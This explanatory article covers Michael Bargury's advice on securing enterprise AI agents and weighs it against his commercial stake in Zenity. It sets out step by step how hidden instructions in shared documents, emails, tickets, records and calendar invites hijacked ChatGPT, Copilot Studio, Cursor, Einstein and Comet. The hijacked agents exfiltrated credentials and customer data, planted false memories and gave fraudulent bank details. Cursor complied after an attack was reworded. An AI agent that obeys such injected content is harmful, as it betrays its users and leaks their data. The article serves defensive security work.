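# Michael Bargury's advice on securing enterprise AI agents and copilots

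## Who Michael Bargury is and why the advice starts from compromise

Michael Bargury is a security researcher and the chief technology officer of Zenity, which sells security software for AI agents. An agent is an AI system that can take actions through tools, such as sending email or changing records, as well as answer questions. Bargury previously worked at Microsoft and served in Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit. He co-founded Zenity in 2021 with Ben Kliger, its chief executive, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Huge exit*. He has also contributed to OWASP, a nonprofit foundation that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, and to MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems.

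Bargury became known for conference talks that show how an outsider can take over commercial AI products. His 2024 talk at Black Hat, an annual security conference in Las Vegas, covered Microsoft Copilot. The word "copilot" is also used generally for an AI assistant built into workplace software that reads the user's mail, files and calendar. His 2025 talk added ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Salesforce's Einstein, the coding tool Cursor and Copilot Studio, Microsoft's kit for building agents. Bargury (2025) wrote in *Pwn the Enterprise* that things had got worse since the previous talk because the assistants could now act and had links to more company data. He gave the same message at the RSA Conference in San Francisco in March 2026.

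His advice to organisations that deploy these products is based on the attacks. He starts from the premise that an attacker who can get text to an agent will eventually control it, and that a security team should plan for this.

### The commercial interest

Bargury has a large financial stake in that premise. Zenity's platform maps the agents in a corporate network, flags permissions broader than a task needs and blocks actions that break a customer's rules, according to Deutscher's *F5 to acquire AI agent security specialist Zenity for $700M* (2026). Those functions match much of what Bargury tells companies to do. On 3 December 2026 F5, an American seller of networking and security tools, signed an agreement to buy Zenity. Regulators still have to approve the deal, which F5 expects to close by April 2027. Bargury holds 10% of the shares and stands to receive about $100 million in cash and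 tens of millions of dollars in stock, according to Globes' *F5 to acquire Israeli cybersecurity co Zenity for $900m* (2026).

Reports put F5's price for Zenity at either $700 million or $900 million, mostly because they count different things. The companies give the lower figure, which *F5 to buy AI agent security firm Zenity for about $700 million* (Otto, 2026) repeats. InsiderPost's *F5 to acquire Zenity for $700 million* (2026), a summary of F5's filing with the US securities regulator, describes it as a "cash-free, debt-free" price, which values the business without the money in its accounts or the debts it owes. The figure also excludes extra equity meant to keep Zenity's employees (Faisal, 2026, *F5 to Buy AI Agent Security Startup Zenity for $700 Million*). Globes counts $750 million in cash and $150 million in stock. If the stock is the retention equity, and the additional $50 million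 in cash pays for cash that Zenity holds (it raised $125 million in August), both figures describe the same deal. This is an inference, and it fits poorly with The Jerusalem Post's report, which adds retention equity to the $900 million for a total of nearly $1 billion. $700 million is the better figure for the price of the business itself.

Bargury's commercial interest doesn't make the attacks less real, and OpenAI paid his team for one of them, as described below. The interest bears more on the remedies. His argument against AI filters is also an argument against products that compete with Zenity's. It applies partly to Zenity's own platform too, since Deutscher mentions AI models that catch malicious activity and an AI assistant that turns an administrator's plain-language description into a rule. Industry standards aren't a fully independent check either, because Zenity Labs, the company's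 research arm, co-leads the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, as Otto reports. A recommendation that appears on Bargury's blog, in Zenity's marketing and in that list may therefore have one origin, and it matters which of them a given piece of advice comes from.

### How a shared document took over ChatGPT

The attack on ChatGPT that Bargury presented in August 2025 depends on a property of large language models, the kind of AI inside ChatGPT and every other product named so far. A model receives the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and any documents or web pages the surrounding software has fetched, all as text. Developers can label the parts, and they train models to respect the labels, but a model can still follow instructions contained in a fetched document. Bargury wrote that "Instructions are data" in his July 2025 blog post *Why Aren't We Making Any Progress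 In Security From AI*.

An attacker exploits this with indirect prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in content that an AI system reads. The system then follows them as if they came from its user. The instructions can arrive in a document, an email or a calendar invitation, so the attacker never needs to start a conversation with the system.

ChatGPT could read such content from company systems because OpenAI had added connectors. A connector is a link that lets an agent read from or act in another system, such as a file store or customer database. The attack worked against anyone who had connected ChatGPT to Google Drive, and the attacker had to know only the victim's email address. The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* gives the sequence:

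1. The attacker prepares a document with instructions that a human reader would not notice and gets it into the victim's Google Drive, for example by sharing it.
2. The victim later asks ChatGPT for something routine, such as a summary of a recent meeting.
3. ChatGPT looks through the connected Drive for relevant files and reads the attacker's document along with the rest.
4. It drops the summary and follows the hidden instructions. It searches the Drive for API keys, the passwords that programs use to log in to other services, and sends them to a server outside the company.

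Security people call that last step exfiltration, meaning moving data out of an organisation to an attacker. ChatGPT searched the Drive with the victim's access, so the attacker did not have to break into Google.

Besides stealing keys, the attacker could use the same way in to plant false notes in ChatGPT, which can store notes about a user and draw on them in later conversations. *Pwn the Enterprise* describes the result as full control over the victim's ChatGPT, in the current conversation and any future one. In one demonstration, a planted memory led ChatGPT to recommend a malicious software library when the victim asked for code, and in another it pushed the victim towards a foolish decision. A company can replace a stolen key once it notices the theft, but bad advice from an assistant that an employee has used for months is much harder to spot. The employee also has no obvious reason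 to connect the advice with a file that somebody shared weeks earlier.

Bargury classes this as a 0click attack, one that succeeds without the victim taking any ill-advised action. The attack waited for the victim to ask ChatGPT for a meeting summary, which is a normal use of the product, so the "zero user interaction" described in some press accounts is not quite accurate. A 1click attack needs one ill-advised action by the victim, such as following a link, and Bargury puts his results on Gemini and Microsoft Copilot in that class. Staff training may help against a 1click attack but not against a 0click attack, because the employee makes no mistake that training could correct.

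### Why blocking one injection does not close the class

OpenAI paid a $1,111 bounty for the report. *Pwn the Enterprise* lists the attack as fixed, with a note in brackets that this means the injection the team used no longer works. This leaves open whether different text planted in the same place would have the same effect.

Bargury expects attackers to get around fixes that only block specific prompts. He made this argument about Microsoft's repair of Copilot Studio in SC Media's *Sloppy AI defenses take cybersecurity back to the 1990s, researchers say* (2025). Microsoft stopped the specific prompts from working and paid a bounty, but he said an attacker can phrase the same instructions another way.

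Rephrased prompt injections are harder to stop than SQL injection, an attack common since the 1990s in which someone types database commands into a web form and a poorly written website runs them. Programmers know how to prevent SQL injection because a database language has a fixed grammar. Software can neutralise the few characters that turn data into a command, or keep the data separate from the command. English has no such characters, so any sentence can serve as an instruction, and so can any paraphrase of it in any language the model reads. An injection filter therefore has to classify text by its meaning, and it does so with another statistical model that will sometimes be wrong.

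An attack that works only sometimes is enough for an attacker who can try again. Suppose a filter stops 99 of every 100 injections and each attempt is independent. An attacker who sends 100 different versions then has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through, and with 500 versions the chance is above 99%. Real attempts are not independent, and a burst of strange documents may alert somebody, so these figures only illustrate how repetition helps the attacker. Bargury's July 2025 post shows ChatGPT refusing to store a malicious memory that he had placed in a Google Drive document. Three weeks later he published a demonstration that successfully planted a memory.

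In the July post, Bargury himself raises a serious counterargument, that AI developers keep improving their models, scores on tests of resistance to injection are rising, and a capable enough model might enforce its limits strictly. He plainly doubts this, and limited evidence from the following year supports him. At Black Hat in August 2026, Zenity Labs presented a class of 0click attacks on agentic browsers, web browsers in which an AI agent reads pages and acts with the user's logged-in accounts. Zenity (2026) reports that the attacks affected every major agentic browser the team tested. This is the company's own account, and it gives no count of failed attempts. It supports the view that such attacks were still possible, but it gives no figures on whether attackers had to work harder than in 2025.

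### Assume prompt injection

This leads to the rule "assume prompt injection", which Rich Harang of Nvidia set out at Black Hat in August 2025, in a talk with his colleague Rebecca Lynch. According to SC Media, Harang told designers to assume when building systems that the language model is vulnerable and will do foolish things. He added that an attacker can use whatever the model can see, and that once an attacker's text has entered a system, designers should not trust anything the model produces afterwards. Bargury took up the rule in his notes on *Sloppy AI defenses*, where he called it "a great takeaway".

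Harang's rule has a precedent in zero trust, an approach to network security that many companies already follow. Older networks trusted any user or device inside the perimeter. Companies that use zero trust assume that an intruder may already be inside, so they check each request separately and grant as little access as possible. "Assume prompt injection" applies the same assumption to the agent. In the ChatGPT case, a company that followed the rule would spend less effort estimating how well ChatGPT resists hidden instructions and more effort working out what a stranger in control of the chat could find in the employee's Drive and where the stranger could send it.

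The likeness to zero trust is limited, because zero trust relies heavily on checking identity and a hijacked agent passes that check. It is still the employee's agent, using the employee's permissions. Kunal Anand, F5's chief product officer, makes this point in a blog post that Otto quotes: "A perfectly valid request can still be the wrong action." Anand also has a product to sell, but the ChatGPT attack supports his point. The user had authorised ChatGPT to search the Drive, and the search for keys used that same permission.

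It is less certain how often agents are compromised in practice. The Jerusalem Post cites an April 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, in which 47% of organisations reported a security incident related to AI agents in the previous year. Those incidents may include ordinary misconfiguration, so the figure doesn't measure how often injections succeed, and the case for the rule rests on the demonstrations instead.

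By 2026 Bargury was describing the problem in less technical language. "AI is just gullible," he told The Register, a technology news site, in March, adding that the team wanted to convince people that "this is actually just persuasion". These quotations come second-hand from an AI-written article, The Daily Perspective's *Enterprise AI Agents Remain Dangerously Vulnerable to Simple Text-Based Attacks* (2026), but two other sources support their substance. The notes to a January interview with Bargury, Today in Tech's *Why every AI agent can be hacked* (2026), already equate prompt injection with persuasion and call agents gullible by design. Snyder (2026), in *This Week in AI Security*, reports the same argument from Zenity's researchers at the RSA Conference.

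The new wording changes what a manager expects, because "injection" sounds like a bug that can be patched. Companies have never managed to eliminate human gullibility, so they limit what one deceived employee can do, for instance by requiring a second signature on payments above a certain size. The same parallel appears in the interview notes, along with a recommendation to treat agents as risky insiders. Because people can learn from being tricked, the metaphor might wrongly suggest that more training will fix an agent too, a hope Bargury wants to discourage.

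He therefore sorts defences by what enforces them. A soft boundary depends on an AI model's behaviour, as with training, system instructions (the developer's standing orders to the model) or a filter model. A hard boundary is one that ordinary software enforces, and an attacker can pass it only through a software flaw.

A security team that assumes compromise can apply the advice in this order. It first inventories its agents, because it can't restrict agents it doesn't know about. It then brings citizen-built agents under control, which are agents made by employees outside the software teams, usually with no-code tools. Next, it applies least privilege, giving each agent only the access its task needs, to limit what an attacker gains by hijacking it. The team then works to keep untrusted content from steering the agents, using hard boundaries where it can build them. Finally, it requires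 human approval for consequential actions and monitors everything else, in case attacks get past the earlier measures.

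## Finding agents, governing employee-built ones and limiting their access

Sakhnov, a deputy chief information security officer at Microsoft, writes in *Securing and governing the rise of autonomous agents* that the first question customers raise about securing agents is whether they know which ones they have. An employee can now build an agent by typing a description of it, and no purchase or software release alerts the security team. Bargury wrote about the same gap before companies had agents of this kind. *Why So Many Security Experts Are Concerned About Low-Code/No-Code Apps* (Bargury, 2022) discusses a survey by the news site Dark Reading that showed how little security teams could see or control the applications their colleagues were building.

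### Taking the inventory

No single console lists every agent. Microsoft's *Agent Security Playbook*, an undated guide in circulation by May 2026, directs administrators to the Microsoft 365 admin centre for the agents deployed there. Sakhnov would also include agents on cloud servers and local machines. The team should also look for agents that are visible from the outside. For a 2024 Black Hat talk, Bargury released CopilotHunter, a tool that finds Copilot Studio bots open to the public. In his notes on the talk, published by Zenity (2024), he points out that a company can use it on its own systems. Any agent that the scan finds but that is missing from the internal list deserves attention first.

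The team then records six things about each agent:

1. Owner: a named person who can explain why the agent has each permission.
2. Who can reach it: everyone who can get text to the agent, including people who can only email an inbox it reads.
3. What starts it: a user's question, an incoming message or a timer. With a message or a timer, there may be no employee watching when the agent runs.
4. Data sources: the files and databases it can search, and how much of each.
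5. Tools: every action, listed separately, because reading a customer record and emailing a stranger carry different risks.
6. Credentials: whether the agent logs in as its user, as the person who built it or under an identity of its own.

These fields come from several places. Zenity advertises an inventory that shows each agent's owner, connected applications, triggers, sharing status and instructions. OpenAI's guide *Agent security in the enterprise* (August 2026) recommends recording each agent's owner and business purpose, the systems and data it can reach, and the actions it can take. Neither list includes credentials, which Bargury has been asking about since 2022.

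### The Copilot Studio attack, field by field

In October 2024 Microsoft released a video of an agent that the consulting firm McKinsey had built in Copilot Studio. The agent watches an inbox for client requests, looks up each client's history and emails the right consultant, with no employee involved. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes a simplified replica that the team built to attack. They connected it to a Salesforce test environment, according to CX Today's *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records*, so the demonstration exposed no real customers.

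A completed inventory record for the replica might look like this. The owner is made up, and Zenity Labs does not say whose Salesforce login the agent used.

| Field | Entry | Weakness it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Head of customer support | None directly, but this person can approve changes to the other entries |
| Who can reach it | Anyone who knows the support address | Strangers can put instructions in front of the agent |
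| What starts it | Every new email in the inbox | An attacker can run the agent at will |
| Data sources | A file matching accounts to support staff; the Salesforce customer database | The agent can read far more than one request needs |
| Tools | Look up customer records; send email | The agent can read in bulk and send the results outside |
| Credentials | A stored login that can read every customer record | A hijacker gets everything the login can read |

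The attack took four emails. The first two got the agent to reveal the names of its data sources and a list of its tools. The third got it to send the whole staff file, and the fourth got it to send customer records from Salesforce. Both Bargury and Zenity Labs describe the result as the company's entire customer database, but Zenity Labs' second *AgentFlayer* post reports dozens of records, as many as fitted into one email. An attacker could presumably have repeated the request to get the rest, but the demonstration did not extract the full database.

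Microsoft rated the flaw critical, fixed it within about two months and paid an $8,000 bounty in April 2025. Zenity Labs tested the fix and concluded that it was mainly a filter for malicious prompts. Such a filter would not change any entry in the table. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025), by an independent specialist who says they are instinctively suspicious of security researchers' reports, still called this one "sobering reading".

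Bargury's team also found more than 3,500 Copilot Studio agents on the public internet. CX Today reports a warning from Zenity that all of them remain open to similar attacks. The scan supports a narrower claim, because it measured only who can reach each agent, the second field in the record. Some of the 3,500 may only answer questions about opening hours, so an attacker would gain little by hijacking them.

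Zenity Labs advises builders to name the exact addresses that can trigger an agent. This works well for an agent that serves colleagues or a fixed set of suppliers, but less well for customer service, where new customers write from unknown addresses and an attacker may have taken over a known one. For customer service agents, it is better to limit the tools. The replica's job was to alert colleagues, so it didn't need a tool that could email people outside the company.

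### What low-code software taught Bargury

Bargury's advice on employee-built agents grew out of his work on low-code and no-code tools, which let people build applications from ready-made parts with little or no programming. Zenity began by securing such applications. Their main weakness was how they handled logins, and this problem carried over to agents.

*Credential Sharing as a Service* (Bargury, 2022) explains how applications built by employees come to share their makers' credentials. An employee who wants an application to read company data would normally request permission and might wait weeks. On a low-code platform, the employee can instead log in once. The platform stores the resulting token, a digital pass that stands in for the password, and the application uses it for everybody. Tokens are supposed to expire quickly, but Bargury wrote that most services issued them for 12 months.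 Anyone who opens the application is working through its maker's account, and the access logs show only the maker.

On some platforms, sharing an application also shares the stored login. Bargury gives the example of an expenses application, where staff who need only to submit their own claims may gain access to the database of everyone's claims. Companies also routinely give contractors guest accounts with access to little more than a chat channel and some files. In his 2023 Black Hat talk, Bargury showed that a guest with a trial licence for Power Apps, Microsoft's low-code tool, could get into company databases, as The Register's *Microsoft 365 guests + Power Apps = security nightmare* (2023) reported.

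The same pattern appeared with agents in Copilot Studio. According to Bargury's 2024 notes, its bots could run on their maker's credentials, and for many months they did so by default. He told PC Gamer, in *Creating your own Microsoft Copilot chatbot is easy*, that early default settings also published bots to the web with no login required. Together, the two settings would let a stranger query a company's data through an employee's account. Microsoft changed the publishing default after Zenity reported it, but bots built earlier kept the old setting. An inventory therefore has to record each agent's actual settings.

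The same concerns come first in an industry standard, the top 10 from the OWASP project on low-code and no-code risks, which Bargury led. It lists account impersonation first and authorisation misuse second. He presented the list in January 2023 alongside findings from scans of more than 100,000 applications, according to RSA Conference's *OWASP Top 10 Security Risks for Low-code/No-code* (2023). Like the OWASP list for agents, this one has ties to Zenity. The company's paper *The 7 Deadly Sins of Low-Code/No-Code Security and How to Avoid them* says it was the basis for the list. The scans are better evidence than the list that the problems were common, though Zenity's customers may not be typical companies.

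### Banning employee-built agents or managing them

Bargury thinks bans on employees building agents fail, and his main evidence is a story in *You Can’t Opt Out of Citizen Development* (Bargury, 2022). The security chief of a multinational logistics company told him that the company would never allow employees to build applications. A few months later, the marketing team had bypassed the software that blocked unapproved cloud services, and other staff were building inside Microsoft Teams, which the company already used. A contractor had also linked an automation tool to the customer database through a shared administrator account, so when the whole marketing team got access to the tool, it also got administrator rights over the database.

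This is one anecdote about an unnamed company, told by someone who sells the alternative to a ban. Microsoft and OpenAI also favour managed building, and both sell tools for building agents. Still, the mechanism is plausible, because office software now includes agent builders, and an employee blocked from one product can open another in a browser, where the security team sees nothing. Narrow prohibitions are easier to justify because administrators can enforce them in software. For example, a company can forbid agents that anyone on the internet can use without logging in, while still letting staff automate their own reports.

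Governing what employees build starts with separate workspaces, which Microsoft calls environments. Practical 365's *Practical Protection* describes an environment as a container for data and applications with its own security boundary. Every organisation begins with one default environment, and everything employees build goes there unless an administrator creates others. By default, any user can create more environments, and CISA's *Microsoft Power Platform*, a US government security baseline, covers how to limit this to administrators. Microsoft's playbook recommends routing new agents to a development or test environment before they go live. An experiment that goes wrong there does little damage, as long as the environment isn't connected to real customer data.

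The next control is review before publication. The playbook describes an approval workflow that can put every Copilot Studio agent through internal review. In *Citizen Development Moves Too Fast for Its Own Good*, Bargury (2024) prefers a more selective approach. He would let employees build freely, have someone take a second look when outside data or vendors are involved, and use automated checks to catch anyone who exceeds approved limits. He warns that people will bypass controls that create too much friction. The McKinsey-style agent would have qualified for a second look because outsiders could start it and it could read customer data. Selective review depends on noticing later changes, since someone can add an email tool to a harmless agent after it passes.

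In a January 2023 column, *No One Wants to Be Governed, Everyone Wants to Be Helped*, Bargury also suggests that security teams help business teams with permissions and configuration, and add controls as they do so. Employees who expect help have more reason to report what they have built, which makes the inventory more complete.

Security teams need a process for removing abandoned agents, because an agent can keep running after its maker changes jobs or forgets about it. Sakhnov recommends giving every agent identity a sponsor and managing it from creation to deactivation. A team can ask owners at fixed intervals whether they still need each agent, and reassign or disable a departing employee's agents on the day the employee leaves. Deleting an agent may not end its access. OpenAI warns that ending a task does not necessarily cancel a token already issued to another service, so the team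 has to revoke the agent's credentials separately.

### Least privilege for two kinds of agent

Least privilege works differently depending on whose identity an agent uses. An agent that acts as its user can reach whatever that user can reach, so the same agent is more dangerous when a finance director uses it than when a trainee does. In his 2024 column, Bargury disputes platform vendors' claim that this is safe because the user could do everything by hand anyway. He argues that people move less data than software does and have common sense. An automation that an employee sets up to share harmless files with a supplier will also send a confidential financial report if one lands in the folder. The agent should therefore get only part of its user's access, such as permission to read one folder. In the attack on ChatGPT and Google Drive, this limit would have confined the search for keys to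 that folder.

An agent with its own identity has a separate account that administrators can monitor, restrict and shut off without locking out an employee. The account has the same permissions no matter who uses the agent, so the company should set them for the least trusted person who can reach the agent. For the customer-service agent, that person is any stranger who sends it an email. This agent can't use its user's permissions instead, because customers don't have accounts on the company's systems.

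The choice also affects what investigators can learn after an attack. Microsoft's playbook recommends running Copilot Studio connectors with the user's own credentials so that logs attribute every action to a person. Bargury objected in 2022 that such logs make it hard to tell the person from the software acting in that person's name. OpenAI's guide requires a distinct identity for the agent and a record of the person on whose behalf it acts. This is the better arrangement where the platform supports it, because investigators need to know both which agent acted and for whom.

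Least privilege would have sharply reduced the loss in the replica. If the lookup tool had returned only the record of the customer who wrote in, and the email tool had been able to reach only colleagues, the same four emails would have exposed at most one record, and only to the company's own staff.

Least privilege can't prevent an attacker from misusing the access an agent still has. The security company Tenable built a travel-booking agent in Copilot Studio with dummy customer data. Its *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) reports that a prompt injection made the agent use its ordinary tool for editing bookings to change a trip's price from $1,000 to $0. Petri's *Researchers Discover Major Data-Leak Risk in Microsoft Copilot Studio AI Agents* blames overly broad permissions. That is a fair criticism of the price change, because an agent that changes travel dates doesn't need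 to edit prices. But if its job included applying discounts, it would need that permission, and an attacker could use it. The company would have to cap the discount or ask a person to approve it.

### AgentForger and agents that appear overnight

An inventory also goes out of date. On 23 July 2026 Zenity disclosed AgentForger, a flaw in ChatGPT's Workspace Agents, which employees build by describing what they want and which can run on a schedule across email, files and chat. Zenity Labs' *AgentForger Part 1* describes an attack that needed only one click. An employee who was logged in to ChatGPT clicked a link to ChatGPT's genuine website that contained an attacker's instructions, and the agent builder carried them out without asking for confirmation. It created an agent, attached services that the employee had already connected, turned off the approval prompts and set the agent to run every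 five minutes. The agent then followed instructions in the attacker's emails.

Zenity Labs' *AgentForger Part 2* describes how the agent, in a test organisation, found a merger document, staff pay data and a password in Slack messages, and emailed them out. It also used the employee's own Teams account to send colleagues a link to a fake login page. In Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026), Bargury said of the attack, "This isn’t a forged request, it’s a forged insider." OpenAI fixed the flaw within four days of Zenity's report on 4 June, and Zenity knows of no evidence that criminals used it.

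An agent that runs every five minutes runs 288 times a day. If a company takes its inventory once a month, an agent that appears just after the count could run more than 8,600 times before the next one. With a nightly count, it could still run up to 288 times. Its inventory record would show several warning signs: a five-minute timer, every available connector and no approvals. The owner field would look reassuring because it would contain a real employee's name, but that employee would never have heard of the agent, so asking them would settle the matter.

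Zenity sells a continuously updated inventory as the solution and argues that it would show a forged agent along with the attacker's instructions. That is a reasonable use for such a product, although Zenity gives no figures for how quickly it would alert someone. Even an instant alert would have come too late to prevent the first run, because the builder immediately tested the new agent on the employee's real accounts. Limits already in place are more useful at that point. A company can restrict who may create agents, and employees can disconnect services they no longer use, since the forged agent could attach only services that the victim had already connected.

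### How the advice compares with Microsoft's and OpenAI's

OpenAI's August 2026 guide agrees with most of this but is stricter about credentials. It recommends short-lived credentials that cover a single task, whereas Bargury mainly asked companies in his 2022 column to curb login sharing. It also recommends a fresh review whenever an agent gains tools, data or autonomy, and testing tools in combination, because an agent that can access sensitive data and send it outside could leak it. That test would have flagged the replica. The guide is weaker on discovery. Its checklist includes an inventory of "pilot and production agent deployments", which suggests agents deployed on purpose, but nobody at the victim's company meant to deploy the agent that AgentForger created.

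Microsoft's playbook is the most practical of these documents because it names the setting or product for each control. Its order of priorities differs from Bargury's and Sakhnov's. It covers keeping track of agents in an appendix, among measures it describes as "not strictly classified as security features". The main chapter recommends blocking anonymous users, which addresses the unsafe publishing default of 2024 but probably not the risk from an agent that any incoming email can start. A company that applied only that chapter could block anonymous users from its customer-service agent's chat window and still depend largely on Microsoft Defender, a threat-detection product, to catch malicious instructions in incoming emails.

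## Keeping untrusted content from steering an agent

After least privilege has limited what a hijacked agent can do, the next step is to make the agent harder to hijack. In a July 2025 post, also published by Zenity Labs as *Why Aren’t We Making Any Progress In Security From AI*, Bargury argued that ordinary software should do this wherever possible. OpenAI had just given ChatGPT its own web browser, and most of the industry was relying on guardrails, which are soft boundaries. Bargury blamed the lack of progress on that reliance.

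### Why the cure for SQL injection doesn't carry over

Programmers brought SQL injection under control partly through taint analysis. They mark each place where a user's input enters a program (a source), each place where the program queries its database (a sink), and the functions that neutralise dangerous characters (sanitisers). A tool then searches the code for any route from a source to a sink that doesn't pass through a sanitiser. Many web frameworks now build the sanitiser into their database library, so programmers get it by default. Bargury considers SQL injection solved as a technical problem, though companies still have to apply the solution.

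Taint analysis requires tracking where data goes, and nobody can do that inside a language model. Suppose ChatGPT opens a document and then searches the web. A log shows both events in order, but a harmless run could produce the same log. It doesn't show whether text from the document ended up in the search query, which would be a leak, or whether the document caused the search, which would be a hijack.

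A guardrail that scans documents takes the sanitiser's place, but Bargury concludes that some input will always get through a soft boundary. He doesn't consider this a bug, because the model was trained to follow instructions. He offers no proof of his prediction, and even if it's right, such inputs could become so rare that most attackers stop looking for them. Still, Brauchler (2025) reached much the same view from outside Zenity in *When Guardrails Aren't Enough*, a Black Hat talk from the security consultancy NCC Group, and treats guardrails as an extra layer behind the main controls.

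A developer can fix the bugs in a hard boundary and can sometimes prove that none remain. But hard boundaries require full knowledge of the environment, so they work best within one vendor's products, while a company can put a soft boundary anywhere.

### Limits that vendors built, and some they removed

Nobody can put a hard boundary inside the model, so Bargury looks for one in the software around it. In 2024 his team found, after long effort, that a file Microsoft Copilot had retrieved could make Copilot start a web search. Microsoft could have given retrieval to a separate agent that was unable to search the web, and instructions hidden in a file could not then have triggered a search.

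A hijacked assistant can also leak data through images. To display an image, a chat window requests it from a web address, and the assistant can write stolen data into that address. Copilot avoided this by not displaying such images. ChatGPT displayed them but first checked that the user had supplied the address. Checking addresses restricts users less than blocking images altogether, but it is harder to get right. Three weeks after the post, *Pwn the Enterprise* showed stolen keys leaving ChatGPT through an invisible image, so the check evidently had a gap.

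Bargury mainly complains that hard boundaries make agents less useful, which gives vendors a reason to drop them. Anthropic had been reluctant to let Claude browse the web, Microsoft had removed links that Copilot wrote, and OpenAI had kept its browsing agent Operator in a separate experimental interface. Bargury wrote that all three limits were gone by July 2025. A security team that approved a product because of such a limit should check that it still exists after major updates.

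### The Cursor and Jira attack

The attack on Cursor, an AI code editor, shows where a company using an AI agent can add its own limits. Many developers connect Cursor to Jira, which tracks software tasks as tickets, and some companies automatically turn customers' support emails into Jira tickets. Bargury's team found hundreds of inboxes set up this way.

In the attack that Zenity Labs published in August 2025, an outsider's message became a ticket, and a developer asked Cursor to deal with it. Cursor followed the ticket's instructions to search for credentials and send them out. It had refused the first attempts but complied after the researcher reworded the request. A setting meant to protect files outside the project didn't stop Cursor from reading them.

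The write-up supports a slightly narrower claim than Bargury's summary, in which credentials leave the developer's machine with no mistake by the developer. The researcher extracted a secret stored with the code while Cursor was in auto-run mode, which lets it act without asking each time. Auto-run was off in the test on dummy cloud credentials elsewhere on the computer, so the last step still needed approval. Zenity Labs says the theft would have succeeded with auto-run on, which is plausible given the first test.

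Ordinary software could break the chain at any of five points:

| Step in the attack | Software limit | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| A support email becomes a ticket | Keep outside tickets in a Jira project that Cursor's login can't open | Reading customers' bug reports without Cursor's help |
| Cursor reads the ticket | Pass on only fixed fields, such as product and severity | Losing the customer's description, often the most useful part |
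| Cursor looks for credentials | Run it in a virtual machine that holds the code but no keys | Setup time, and running tests that need real keys elsewhere |
| Cursor contacts the attacker's website | Let that machine reach only approved addresses | Asking for access whenever documentation is on a new site |
| Cursor posts the secret on the ticket | Give its Jira login read-only access | Writing comments and closing tickets by hand |

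The virtual machine is probably the most worthwhile defense, because it removes the secret the attacker wants but still lets Cursor read tickets and write code. If the company only restricted web access, the secret could still leak through a ticket comment. If comments are copied back to the company's support system, the attacker might receive it in a customer-service reply.

Zenity Labs recommends approving each connector, turning auto-run off by default and limiting the commands that Cursor may run unattended. It also suggests a file that lists what Cursor should ignore, but warns that this is a best-effort control. Cursor's makers called the problem a known issue, recommended the same file and advised users to install only connectors that reach trusted content. Support tickets are untrusted, as is much of what makes the Jira connector useful.

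### The Agents Rule of Two

Snyk Labs' *What is the “Cursor + Jira MCP 0-Click” vulnerability?* (2025) analyses the attack as a flow from untrusted input, through an agent that can act, to sensitive data. Meta turned the same ingredients into a design rule in October 2025. Under its Agents Rule of Two, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of these properties in one session:

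- A: it processes untrusted content.
- B: it can reach private data or sensitive systems.
- C: it can change things or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three requires human approval or some other reliable check. Cursor had all three in the Jira attack.

Bargury welcomed the rule in his online notes, mbgsec's *Agents Rule of Two*, writing "Hard boundaries becoming popular!" He particularly liked its treatment of a travel assistant that reads the web and has access to the user's private details. Meta's design still lets the assistant communicate, but it can open only web addresses that come from trusted sources and can't construct its own. This prevents an attacker from hiding stolen data in an address. He also approved of running a research agent in a browser with no logged-in accounts.

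Bargury was less convinced by Meta's coding agent, which can change production systems and is therefore supposed to read only trusted material. Meta proposes filtering the material by author. He replied that this sounds very difficult, because most code changes have no cryptographic signature to prove who wrote them.

His most serious objection concerns email. An inbox contains untrusted messages from strangers and private messages from colleagues, so an agent that opens it has both A and B. Software could sort messages by verified sender, but a customer's email can be both confidential and hostile, and a colleague may forward an attacker's text. Under the rule, an email assistant then couldn't send messages unsupervised, which is what many buyers want it to do.

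Bargury also asks whether C covers changes to an agent's own memory. It should, because the false memories an attacker planted in ChatGPT persisted after the conversation ended. His August 2025 demonstration on Google's Gemini shows another gap. A user asked for a supplier's bank details and received the attacker's. Gemini didn't have to alter a record or send a message, because the user would make the payment. The Rule of Two reduces theft and unauthorised actions, but a company still needs an independent check on facts that lead to large payments.

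### How Einstein's limit failed

In July 2025, Bargury gave Salesforce Einstein, the AI assistant in Salesforce's customer database, as one example of a hard boundary. When Einstein looked up records, ordinary code displayed them on the screen without the model reading them. He wrote that nobody could inject instructions that way until "someone finds a bypass". He promised more at Black Hat, and his team presented a bypass that August.

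Zenity Labs' *Prompt Mines* explains how both accounts can be true. The records bypassed the model when they arrived but stayed in the conversation. If the employee then asked a follow-up question, the model could draw on those records, including any text an attacker had planted in them. Outsiders could plant a record through a public support form or support email address. The employee only had to ask for open support cases and then ask about the first one. Einstein displayed only three records, so the planted text didn't have to appear on the screen.

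In the demonstration, Einstein replaced the email addresses of the company's contacts with one that the attacker controlled, which would divert customer correspondence. Einstein couldn't change records by default, so the attack also required an administrator to have added an optional action for updating contacts, which took two clicks. Without that action, planted text could still make Einstein give false answers, as an earlier test showed.

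The failure doesn't quite fit Bargury's scheme, in which attackers get past hard boundaries through software bugs. Salesforce's code worked as designed, but the design covered only one of the ways a record could reach the model. A buyer who is told that a model doesn't read its tools' output should ask whether it reads that output when the user asks the next question. Salesforce could prevent this by removing lookup results from the conversation, but users could then no longer ask follow-up questions about them. Salesforce told Bargury's team that its engineers knew of the problem and were working on it, but gave no date for a fix. The attack still worked when Zenity Labs published.

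### Comet's repeated repairs

Perplexity had to repair a hard boundary in its agentic browser, Comet, more than once. Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes an attack that began with a calendar invitation. When the user asked Comet to accept the meeting, hidden instructions led the agent to the attacker's website and then to files on the user's computer, and the agent sent out their contents. Any browser can open local files, but normally only the user decides when it does.

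Zenity Labs reported the attack in October 2025. On 23 January 2026, Perplexity delivered a fix that blocked the agent from opening local file addresses, regardless of the model's output, but still let users open them. Four days later, Zenity Labs reported that the agent could still reach the files through a differently written address. Perplexity issued a second patch on 11 February, and Zenity Labs confirmed it on 13 February. A Zenity commentary that presents the repair as exemplary dates the second patch to the day of the second report, but the detailed timeline shows only that work began that day.

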